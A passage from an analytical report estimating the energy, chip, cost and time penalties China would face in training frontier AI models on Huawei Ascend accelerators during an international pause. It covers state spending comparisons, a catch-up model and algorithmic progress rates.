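Smaller transistors hold less charge and can run at lower voltages, so each operation takes less energy. Blablová and Rahman list the 16-bit speed and rated power of several accelerators. Dividing power by speed gives the energy per operation in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. The last column gives the electricity needed for a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. It assumes that the whole system draws twice as much power as its chips, as is roughly true of Huawei's and Nvidia's large systems, and that every chip has the same utilisation and goodput as the Ascends.

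| Chip | Process | Year | Energy per FLOP (pJ) | Run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 12nm | 2017 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Nvidia A100 | 7nm | 2020 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Ascend 910B | 7nm-class | 2022 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 7nm-class | 2024 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 5nm-class | 2022 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Nvidia B200 | 5nm-class | 2024 | 0.44 | 0.7 |
| Nvidia B300 | 5nm-class | 2025 | 0.48 | 0.7 |

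Energy per operation fell by a factor of 1.9 from the V100 to the A100 and by a factor of 1.8 from the A100 to the H100. Better design explains part of each gain. The B200 uses 37 per cent less energy per operation than the H100 without moving to a new class of process, and Huawei's 7nm-class chips use less on paper than Nvidia's A100. The BR100, which Biren designed for TSMC's 7nm process, would have needed 0.54 pJ per operation, less than the H100, but it never reached volume production. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that Rubin, made on a 3nm-class process, delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, but that figure covers the whole system and reflects changes in design and number format as well as process.

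The process therefore explains only part of the power penalty. In the results table, the 910C uses 5.9 times as much electricity as the B300 for the same run. That gap is the product of four factors:

- 1.9 for the energy of a 16-bit operation
- 1.8 because the B300 can train in 8 bits and the 910C cannot
- 1.1 for the extra power of switches, optics and processors
- 1.5 for the time that Ascends lose to failures while still drawing power

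More than half of the 910C's disadvantage would disappear if it could train in 8 bits and failed as rarely as Nvidia's chips. The 950DT can train in 8 bits.

Comparisons of whole supernodes in 16-bit arithmetic give a similar result. By Tom's Hardware's figures, a CloudMatrix 384 draws 1.87 watts for every TFLOPS (10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second) of peak speed, 2.3 times as much as Nvidia's GB200 rack. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put the ratio at 2.5. They count 6,912 optical transceivers in each supernode, most of them for the fast network that joins the 384 chips.

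### How old a process could be

A 14nm chip would probably perform much like the V100, which TSMC made on a 12nm process. Matching 100,000 950DTs would take 800,000 such chips. Making them would take only about 29,000 wafers if each die were as large as the V100's 815 mm² and the line had 0.1 defects per cm². Memory would be a far greater problem. The V100 carries four stacks of HBM, so at a packaging yield of 80 per cent the cluster would need 4 million stacks, more than twice the 1.6 million that CXMT is estimated to produce in 2026. A chip in the cluster would also fail about every three minutes.

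Blablová and Rahman's data include no 28nm chips. If the trend in their data extends back to 28nm, energy per operation would be two to four times the V100's, so a 28nm chip drawing the same power would be slower by the same factor. Matching the 950DT cluster would then take roughly 1.5 to 3 million chips, with a failure every one or two minutes. Even if each restart took only one minute, restarts would take up most of the run.

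Electricity is a weaker limit. The middle target would take 3.7 TWh at 14nm and perhaps 7 to 13 TWh at 28nm. Electricity would be a major expense only for the largest target on 28nm chips, which would take around 100 TWh and cost about $10 billion.

Chips made on a 14nm process could still handle the smallest target, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 V100-class chips would finish it in about 100 days, and 28nm chips might need between seven months and a year. Between the smallest and the middle target, 14nm becomes impractical, mainly because of memory and the number of chips that must work in sync. Shutting down every 7nm-class line in China would therefore put the larger runs out of reach for a long time, but might not prevent a run the size of LongCat-2.0's.

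### Whether China has the electricity

A cluster of 100,000 Ascends would draw about 150 MW, and one of 500,000 about 750 MW, less than a single large power station produces. China generates about 10,000 TWh a year. Reaching the middle target on 950DTs would use around 0.01 per cent of that. Reaching the largest would use 0.12 per cent of one year's output, spread over nearly two years on 500,000 chips.

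Patel and colleagues write in their CloudMatrix analysis that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid. They conclude that silicon, not power, limits Chinese AI. The calculation supports that conclusion for training. Training can run far from users, so a developer can choose a site for its power supply. The site still needs a strong enough grid connection, which can take time to build. An inefficient chip is a much smaller handicap in a country with spare electricity than in one where data centres wait years for a connection.

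### What the chips sell for

In 2022, Huawei's 910B matched Nvidia's H100 on paper in computing speed per dollar, with about a third of the H100's 16-bit speed at about a third of the price, according to Blablová and Rahman. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's newer B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, based on 4-bit speeds and prices of roughly $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT.

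The assumed 950DT price is out of date. *Huawei-Aktie*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Huawei raised its indicated price by about 60 per cent in three months to $37,300, level with Nvidia's B200. At that price the 4-bit gap grows to 6.3, though 8-bit speed matters more for training.

| Chip | Price | GFLOPS per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, Epoch AI's assumption | $20,000 | 50 |
| Ascend 950DT, September 2026 | $37,300 | 27 |
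| Ascend 950PR, September 2026 | $12,000 | 83 |
| Ascend 910C (16-bit), September 2026 | $16,400 | 46 |
| Nvidia B300, Epoch AI's price | $40,000 | 113 |
| Nvidia B300, Adamson and colleagues' price | $53,000 | 85 |

The B300 gives 3.2 to 4.2 times as much 8-bit speed per dollar as a 950DT at the September price, but hardly more than a 950PR. The two Ascends use the same compute dies, but the 950DT costs 170,000 yuan (about $25,000) more. Most of the difference must be the cost of memory. Mint reports that Chinese chipmakers pay several times the foreign price for HBM on the grey market. At the Shenzhen broker's price of about $4,000 a unit, four stacks would account for about $16,000 of the difference.

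The same price gap makes the 950PR attractive for pre-training. If it matched the 950DT's utilisation, training to the middle target would cost about $0.46 billion instead of $1.2 billion, though its slower memory may prevent that. The older 910C is also cheaper to train on than the 950DT at these prices, but Huawei's supply of it will end when the stockpiled memory runs out.

Actual purchases remain small. The first cluster of 950DTs began operating in November 2026 in a project that cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million), according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At the September price, that sum would buy at most 4,000 cards.

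### Price and production cost

The Financial Times reported in early 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC charges 40 to 50 per cent more for 5nm and 7nm products than TSMC does for similar processes. SMIC's wafers also produce fewer working dies. If its yield is between a third and a half of TSMC's, each working die costs up to 4.5 times as much as one from TSMC.

That need not be prohibitive, because logic dies are a small part of an accelerator's price. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei paid about $500 million for the TSMC wafers it obtained through Sophgo. If those orders covered all 2.9 million of its TSMC dies, each die cost about $170. Even at 4.5 times that, the two dies in a 910C would cost about $1,550, less than a tenth of the accelerator's price.

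The $170 figure also implies a price of $7,000 to $14,000 per TSMC wafer, depending on how many of the 80 dies worked. If SMIC charged $25,000 for a wafer on its newer N+3 process, the logic for 100,000 950DTs would cost between $90 million and $260 million, in a cluster worth $5.9 billion. The low yield matters much more for how many chips China can make than for what they cost.

Comparing sale prices understates the penalty, because Nvidia's prices are far above its costs. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, has been around 70 to 75 per cent, so a B300 that sells for $53,000 would cost about $13,000 to $16,000 to make. Huawei does not publish its margin on Ascends. If it were 50 per cent, the B300 would provide about six times as much 8-bit speed as an Ascend per dollar of production cost, compared with 3.2 times per dollar of sale price. The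 two ratios would be equal only if Huawei's margin matched Nvidia's.

Production cost reflects what a state gives up for the chips better than their price does. Any profit that Huawei, SMIC or CXMT makes stays in the country, and the government could order them to sell for less. Money paid to smugglers for Korean memory mostly leaves the country. If Chinese HBM replaced the smuggled stacks, the real cost of a 950DT could fall well below $37,300 even if its official price did not.

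### Experiments and serving users

By Denain and Wu's figures, the final run takes between a tenth and a quarter of a research programme's compute spending. A programme that included a final run at the middle target on 950DTs would therefore cost roughly $5 billion to $12 billion and take 130 to 320 million chip-days. If a state-backed developer had about 357,000 950s, a third of Huawei's 2026 output, the programme would occupy all of them for one to two and a half years. Some of that work could move to older Ascends and other brands of chip, freeing the 950s for the final run.

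A programme built around a run the size of Kimi K3 is much more manageable. Using the inputs above, it would occupy 34,000 to 85,000 950DTs for a year. Cunningham estimates 50,000 to 100,000 950-class chips for much of a year.

Serving the finished model can take more chip time than training it. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's users and business customers generate 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, counting both prompts and answers. DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei accelerators could handle 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day with V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion with a mix that is mostly the smaller V4-Flash. A year of serving on those accelerators uses 5.8 million chip-days, nearly five times the roughly 1.2 million that pre-training V4-Pro would take on 950DTs.

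Chinese chips are at less of a disadvantage in serving models than in training them. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 serves about three times as many tokens as a 950DT. At the September price, three 950DTs cost about twice as much as one B300 card, while the Chinese hardware for a training run costs nearly five times as much as the Nvidia hardware.

Serving users competes with training for the same chips. The 160,000 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia would provide 58 million chip-days a year, almost twice what the middle target needs, but DeepSeek wants them mainly for serving users. A holdout that valued the model above the business could train first and let users wait, but the lost revenue could easily exceed the electricity bill for the run.

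## What extra cost a state would accept

Repeating Grok 4's training run on Ascend 950DTs would cost about five times as much as on Nvidia B300s, and the research programme around it would bring the total cost to between $5 billion and $12 billion. A company free to buy either chip would choose the cheaper one, but a government that cannot get Nvidia's chips, or does not want to depend on them, has to decide whether the model is worth the extra money.

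China could afford a $12 billion programme, which equals 0.06 per cent of its output and 0.3 per cent of its main government budget. In 2025 its output was about 140 trillion yuan, or roughly $21 trillion, and the budget was about 29 trillion yuan. These small shares are weak evidence that Beijing would pay, because almost any single project looks small beside a whole economy. China's existing spending on replacing foreign technology is better evidence.

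### What China already pays to replace foreign chips

The longest-running commitment is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, about $100 billion in total, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China backs chipmakers as 'one team,' while Korean firms go it alone*. Fortune (2024) reported that the third round came from the central government and state-owned banks and enterprises. The fund invests in companies, so the state may recover some of the money. In December 2025 officials were considering another 200 to 500 billion yuan in support, according to Trivium China's *China reportedly considering tremendously large chip support package* (2025). This would add to existing aid, according to Asianet Newsable. It is unclear whether Beijing went ahead.

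The history of the memory maker CXMT suggests that officials will wait years for a return. The city of Hefei provided about 80 per cent of the money for the company's first DRAM project in 2016. Between 2023 and 2025 CXMT lost 21.1 billion yuan while spending 185.2 billion, about twice its revenue, on research and equipment. It has since become very profitable, and was valued at roughly 500 billion yuan on its first day of stock-market trading, according to Cunningham. CXMT's investors accepted years of losses on a company that could eventually sell its products, but they might be less patient with a model that nobody would pay for.

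Beijing may also spend $295 billion on data centres over five years, mostly with government debt, under a draft plan described in Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. At least 80 per cent of the technology would come from domestic suppliers. Adding the power grid could raise the total to 5 trillion yuan ($738 billion), according to Avcioglu's (2026) *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*, which notes that the government had not confirmed the plan as of June. In October the Communist Party and the State Council issued guidelines for a national computing network, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*.

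An official Chinese five-year plan calls for 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030, according to City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*. China had 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* reports that the plan includes sites with 100,000 or more accelerators, large enough for a training run at the middle target. It puts spending on information infrastructure at 3.7 trillion yuan, which probably covers telephone networks as well as AI.

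### Cheap power and purchase mandates

Some Chinese provinces already compensate data centres for using less efficient chips. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia halve the price of electricity for data centres that run on domestic chips, to about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kWh, according to Tom's Hardware. There are also cash incentives, reportedly large enough to run a data centre for about a year. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that companies had complained to regulators about the cost of domestic chips, and that those using foreign chips get no discount.

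Domestic chips use 30 to 50 per cent more power than Nvidia's H20, according to TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption*. With electricity at half price, a data centre running them would pay 25 to 35 per cent less for power than one running H20s at full price. The discount would not close the gap with the newer B300, which needs about a fifth as much electricity as the 950DT for the same run. But it would cost the provinces little. If 0.4 yuan per kWh is half the usual price, subsidising the 1.2 TWh needed for the middle target would cost them 480 million yuan, or about $70 million.

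The real cost to China may be lower still. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) argues that Beijing appears to want data centres to absorb surplus renewable power. Using electricity that would otherwise be wasted costs the country almost nothing, but a training run also needs power when the wind drops.

The purchase mandates are stronger evidence, because they keep companies from buying better products. Beijing banned purchases of certain Nvidia chips in September 2025, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025). It also kept the H200 out of China after Washington approved its sale, The Wire China reports. At $30,000, an H200 would provide about 66 GFLOPS of 8-bit speed per dollar, 2.4 times as much as a 950DT at the September 2026 price. Nine Chinese AI chips have passed a government security review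 that clears them for sensitive sectors, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*.

The ban had gaps, since Nvidia still sold some licensed chips to China in 2026. Mandates also put most of the cost on the companies that have to buy the chips, so they are better evidence of what Beijing will make companies pay than of what it will pay itself.

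It is harder to tell whether SMIC runs its low-yield lines for political or commercial reasons. In early 2024 commentators thought its plan to make 5nm chips for Huawei was more a political project than a commercially feasible one, according to Asia Times. Chip engineers told the site that the chips could cost several times as much as ones made with EUV. But Huawei could not buy from TSMC, and a phone needs only one small processor die, so an expensive die can still make commercial sense in an expensive phone. The reported government order that SMIC license its 7nm-class processes to Hua Hong is clearer evidence of political direction.

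### American spending in the same year

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes SpaceX, which owns xAI, and puts the total at up to $828 billion. The draft Chinese plan averages $59 billion a year, about 7 per cent of the larger total. The first four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, so the five-year Chinese sum would cover a little over four months of their spending at that rate.

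The totals are not directly comparable, because Chinese data centres cost less to build, the draft plan leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and the American figures include Amazon's warehouses. The imbalance is still large enough to put China far behind in a race. Under a pause, however, the cost of one training programme matters more than the gap in total spending. A run at the middle target would cost an extra $1 billion on Ascends, which the five American companies spend in about ten hours.

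American companies are also closer to the limit of what their investors will accept. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value in one day at the end of October, partly because of AI spending. The Chinese government does not answer to shareholders, but it has debts, and Bloomberg describes government spending in other areas as beginning to shrink.

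### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon, show how much the United States was willing to spend on technology it considered vital. The table compares them with Chinese plans and with the cost of training programmes on 950DTs. The Chinese shares are based on 2025 output.

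| Programme | Total cost | Share of national output per year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | About $2 billion | 0.4% in its peak year |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | About $26 billion | 0.4% in its peak year |
| Big Fund, third round, over five years (assumed) | 344 billion yuan | 0.05% |
| Draft data-centre plan, over five years | 2 trillion yuan | 0.3% |
| The same plan with the power grid | 5 trillion yuan | 0.7% |
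| Middle-target programme, in one year | $5–12 billion | 0.02–0.06% |
| Largest-target programme, over three years | $50–120 billion | 0.08–0.2% |

The Apollo share of output, 0.4 per cent, would be about $83 billion a year for China. Either training programme would cost less than that, so neither would require unprecedented spending. The draft data-centre plan alone is close to the Apollo share.

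The comparison cannot show that Beijing would choose to spend the money. The United States paid for the atomic bomb in wartime, when it feared that Germany might build one first, and for Apollo in open rivalry with the Soviet Union. After winning the race to the Moon, NASA cancelled the last three planned landings. Such comparisons also tend to leave out projects that governments abandoned, such as the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that the US Congress cancelled in 1993 after spending about $2 billion on it.

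A programme's cost as a share of economic output also doesn't show whether it is physically feasible. The programme with the largest target would need between 1.3 and 3 million 950DT chips running for three years, and Huawei will probably make about 320,000 in 2026.

### What the model would be worth

Economic value alone could justify the middle target if the new model improved enough on those China already has. An extra 0.1 per cent of China's output would be worth about $21 billion a year, more than the whole programme would cost. But Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 probably provide much of the benefit already, so a model trained with 20 times as much computation could add little.

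Military and political motives could matter more. Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at a government-backed network laboratory in Nanjing, wrote in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* in October that computing power is "a matter of national security". He had an interest in the claim, because he was arguing for the kind of national computing network his laboratory works on. A government that shared his view, and feared that the coalition's existing models gave its rivals an advantage, might pay for parity without expecting a commercial return.

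The coalition's response could easily cost China more than the chips would. China exported about $3.8 trillion of goods in 2025. Losing 1 per cent of those sales for a year would cost $38 billion, three times the upper estimate for the middle-target programme. Whether China would accept the cost of a frontier run therefore depends heavily on how the coalition treats a state that refuses to pause.

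### Signs of a limit

If DeepSeek and Moonshot keep Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs, as Cunningham believes, Beijing has let two of its leading developers put speed and reliability ahead of self-sufficiency. This is good evidence that China does not accept the full penalty while it has an alternative. It is weaker evidence of what China would do during a pause, because a coalition would cut off new Nvidia chips and the existing ones would wear out.

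There is also some discontent about money already spent. ServerNews reports that some of the data centres built to move computing to western China stand idle and their operators struggle to sell the capacity. In October Xi Jinping warned against disorderly expansion while visiting a computing hub in Inner Mongolia, according to Ginger River Review. The idle buildings suggest that officials will tolerate waste, at least for a while, and show that subsidies can produce data centres without the large clusters of matching chips that a frontier run needs.

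### What the same chips could do instead

Prices understate the cost of a training run because SMIC's production lines and Huawei's accelerators have other uses. By the earlier die and yield formulas, the wafers needed for 100,000 Ascend 950s could instead produce about 1.2 to 2.4 million processors the size of the Kirin 9030. If each went into an $800 phone, Huawei would give up roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in sales. That is a substantial sum, but Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year and could use the accelerators for several years.

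Lost AI services could be a greater sacrifice. At the rate Cunningham estimates for DeepSeek's Huawei accelerators, 100,000 of them could process 19 to 30 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro. Huawei board member Tao Jingwen put China's total consumption at over 30 trillion tokens a day in August 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Use has grown since then, and much of that traffic probably went to smaller models. Even so, using a cluster for 11 months on the middle target would take up enough capacity to serve a large part of the country.

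If Huawei lost its supply from TSMC, SMIC would also have to make chips for network switches. These would use fewer wafers than phone chips but would be harder to postpone, because a government could more easily accept older phones for a year than data centres without switches.

### What money can and cannot buy quickly

In 2025, Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei's cloud business, described the company's approach as trading space, bandwidth and energy for computing power. China can buy more of all three, but it may not be able to get more memory and wafers, because new supply depends on equipment that a coalition could withhold.

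| Penalty | What would cover it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| High price per chip | Subsidies, or orders to sell for less | At once |
| Extra electricity | Lower tariffs, then new power stations | Months to a few years |
| More chips per run | Purchases, up to the limit of annual output | Months |
| Immature software | Engineers and practice runs | Probably a year or more |
| Too little HBM | New lines for drilling and stacking dies | Years |
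| Too few wafers for accelerators | Orders to SMIC to drop other customers | About eight months |
| Too few wafers in total | More scanners and new fabs | Years, if the tools are available |

When supply is fixed, more money mainly raises the price. The 950DT's price was already climbing steeply in 2026 because of the memory shortage, and a subsidy for buyers would probably have pushed it higher without producing more HBM. Supply limits rich companies too. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald.

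A state can sometimes find a substitute for a scarce input. Copper was short during the Second World War, so the Manhattan Project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets that separated uranium. Huawei made a similar substitution by using slower memory in the 950PR, though this has a larger effect on performance. The Big Fund is also moving money towards advanced packaging, equipment and computing chips, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). Those are the right places to spend it, but new capacity takes a long time to build. CXMT needed almost a decade to become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, even though it could buy foreign tools for most of that time.

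### A tenfold penalty on a $1 billion run

If a leading American developer spent $1 billion on a final training run, it would get about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at the B300 prices and speeds used above, four times Grok 4's total. The same run on 950DTs would cost nearly five times as much. In a more pessimistic case, China would pay ten times as much, or $10 billion. The extra $9 billion is about 61 billion yuan.

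| Compared with | Extra cost as a share |
|---|---|
| China's output in 2025 | 0.04% |
| Main government budget | 0.2% |
| Official defence budget in 2025, about 1.8 trillion yuan | 3.4% |
| One year of the draft data-centre plan | 15% |
| Third round of the Big Fund | 18% |
| Five US companies' capital spending in 2026 | 1.1% |

If the experiments carried the same penalty, the whole programme would cost between $44 billion and $104 billion. Spread over three years, that is at most 0.17 per cent of China's annual output, less than half of Apollo's peak share of American output. Beijing could pay this if it considered the model a matter of national security, but the spending would be hard to justify on commercial grounds.

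The cause of the cost penalty matters more than its size because it determines how many chips the run needs. If training on Ascends cost ten times as much because the chips ran at about half the assumed speed, $10 billion would pay for about 280 million chip-days. Finishing in a year would take 760,000 chips, which would cost $45 billion up front and make up more than two-thirds of the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If the chips instead ran at the assumed speed but cost a little over twice as much, the run would still cost $10 billion but would need only about 360,000 chips for a year, roughly the third of Huawei's output that a state-backed developer might get.

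## Catching up with a frozen frontier during a pause

A holdout that cannot buy more chips right away can still gain ground by waiting. During a pause the frontier stays fixed, while the holdout adds chips every year and better training methods reduce the FLOP it needs to catch up.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this usual measure of China's lag backward-looking, because it shows how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. How long China would take to catch up during a pause depends on the forward-looking gap, the time the follower needs to reach today's best model, which can only be forecast.

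### A simple model

Suppose the frozen frontier took F FLOP to train with the methods known when the pause began. The holdout's training cluster starts with a useful output of P FLOP a year and grows by a factor g each year. Better methods divide the FLOP needed by a factor a each year. If the holdout waits w years and then trains with the cluster and methods it has by then, it catches up after

w + (F ÷ P) ÷ (g × a)<sup>w</sup> years

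Starting at once means a long run with old methods, but waiting too long wastes time. The total time, waiting plus training, is shortest when the run lasts 1 ÷ ln(g × a) years. If a run started on the first day would take less time than that, the holdout finishes soonest by starting immediately.

The cluster of 100,000 Ascend 950DTs from the cost estimates delivers 5.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> useful FLOP a year, the value used here for P. A developer with a third of Huawei's 2026 output of 950s could build this cluster and have about 250,000 chips left for experiments.

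In the slow case, China's computing power grows by 25 per cent a year. China will own roughly 2.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and its factories could add about 500,000 a year without imported chips. In the fast case, its computing power doubles every year, the pace of Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Huawei's output in 2030.

For the largest target, 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, with slow chip growth and a threefold algorithmic gain each year, a run started on the first day would take 8.8 years. The holdout catches up soonest by waiting 1.9 years, by which time the FLOP needed has fallen to 6.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the cluster has grown by half. The run then takes nine months, so the holdout catches up after 2.6 years. The same steps give the other results.

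| Frozen frontier (FLOP) | Chip growth a year | No algorithmic gains | 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.25× | 11 months | 10 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2× | 11 months | 10 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.25× | 7.5 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2× | 4.1 years | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |

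Chip growth and algorithmic progress matter little for the smaller frontier, because the cluster could finish that training run in 11 months without either. For the larger frontier, the wait depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. If chip growth is slow, raising the rate of algorithmic improvement from threefold to 16-fold a year cuts the wait almost in half. Faster chip growth shortens the wait by six months if algorithms improve threefold a year, but by less than two months if they improve 16-fold.

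The size of the starting cluster also matters, because the catch-up time depends only on the ratio of F to P and the two growth rates. A holdout with a cluster a tenth as strong would take as long to reach the smaller frontier as the table gives for the larger one. A weaker start is realistic, since Meituan's cluster for LongCat-2.0 delivered only a quarter to a third of the output assumed here, after adjusting for the different way of counting FLOP. Starting from that level would add about a year to the 2.6 years in the example.

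The model also assumes that the cluster works on the first day of the pause, but assembling 100,000 950DTs and fixing their software could take another year. Larger clusters fail more often, so the doubling in the fast case would have to come partly from faster chips.

### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress here means the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. For years the standard figure was a factor of about three a year, from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six.

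Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models of one generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297 ÷ 0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

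The estimate is fragile because k comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of four, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Across all three families, the plausible range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the best methods at each date, whatever their capability, they got a factor of nine. They also had to assume that methods improve equally fast for small and large runs, because they lacked the data to test this.

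Ho and colleagues excluded from this estimate any models they knew had learned from a stronger model's outputs. That makes sense for measuring new ideas, but a holdout would use any help it could get. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) therefore measures catch-up directly. It is by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. For a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the team measured how fast the least training compute any model had used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave almost 60-fold. The team's overall estimate, which also draws on other research, is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from two-fold to 200-fold.

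Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba are consistent with the higher rates. According to the full post, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored better. At that pace, training compute would fall about 40-fold in a year.

The method can greatly overstate progress when an inefficient model sets the starting point. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with a fraction of the compute. For that score, the method gives a yearly gain of 30,000-fold, which reflects Grok 3's inefficiency rather than years' worth of discoveries made in a week. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowers the weighted average to 44 but leaves the median at 16, so the median is the better estimate.

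Two other biases push the estimate up. Newer models do more computation while answering, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute. Developers also tune newer models to the tests. A critic who raised such objections still agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up. He forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall about 13-fold by September 2026, while the team forecast 20-fold. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, so it is hard to check which forecast was closer.

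Comparing Grok 4 with Kimi K3 gives a similar answer. K3 came out a year after Grok 4 and took about one twenty-third as many FLOP to train, based on an assumed amount of training text. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, K3 is probably the better model. But Grok 4 was unusually inefficient, so methods improved less than this comparison suggests. That inefficiency also makes the smaller frozen frontier in the table harder to match than Grok 4 itself, because that frontier represents a model trained with as many FLOP as Grok 4 but with the methods of late 2026.

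A sixfold gain is a reasonable central estimate for a holdout. It could plausibly gain 16-fold while it can still learn from a leader, but might gain closer to threefold if most outside help stopped.

### Why following is cheaper

A follower avoids much of the leader's trial and error. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

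Open weights save more, because a developer can continue training a finished model instead of starting from scratch. Huawei's partners did this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Chinese companies release many of the best open models, so a coalition could not cut off access to them.

The most disputed way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer prompts a stronger model and trains its own on the answers. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent by training it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's best model, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Epoch AI puts the text needed to distil R1 at about 4 billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of the amount used to pre-train LongCat-2.0. The Hindustan Times also reports that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in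 five months.

A holdout that relied on distillation would still need a large model of its own, because smaller distilled models score lower. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 71.5 per cent on the science test GPQA, while distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1 and 33.8 per cent. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly serve to get a model started and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning. A holdout would need its own chips for the reinforcement learning. Kyle Chan told the US House committee on China that distillation does not fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories, which have also made real innovations.

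ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the benefit of following the leaders, using work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation closes about half of that gap. Chinese developers also save money by buying training data and practice tasks months after American companies have paid full price for them. ChinaTalk calls this effect "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream.

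If a 16-fold advantage is equivalent to 13 months, the leader's effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. Fivefold annual growth in training compute and a 2.6-fold annual algorithmic gain would together produce that rate. The ChinaTalk estimate therefore fits the low end of the range for algorithmic gains, with the benefit of following the leader counted separately.

### What a pause would take away

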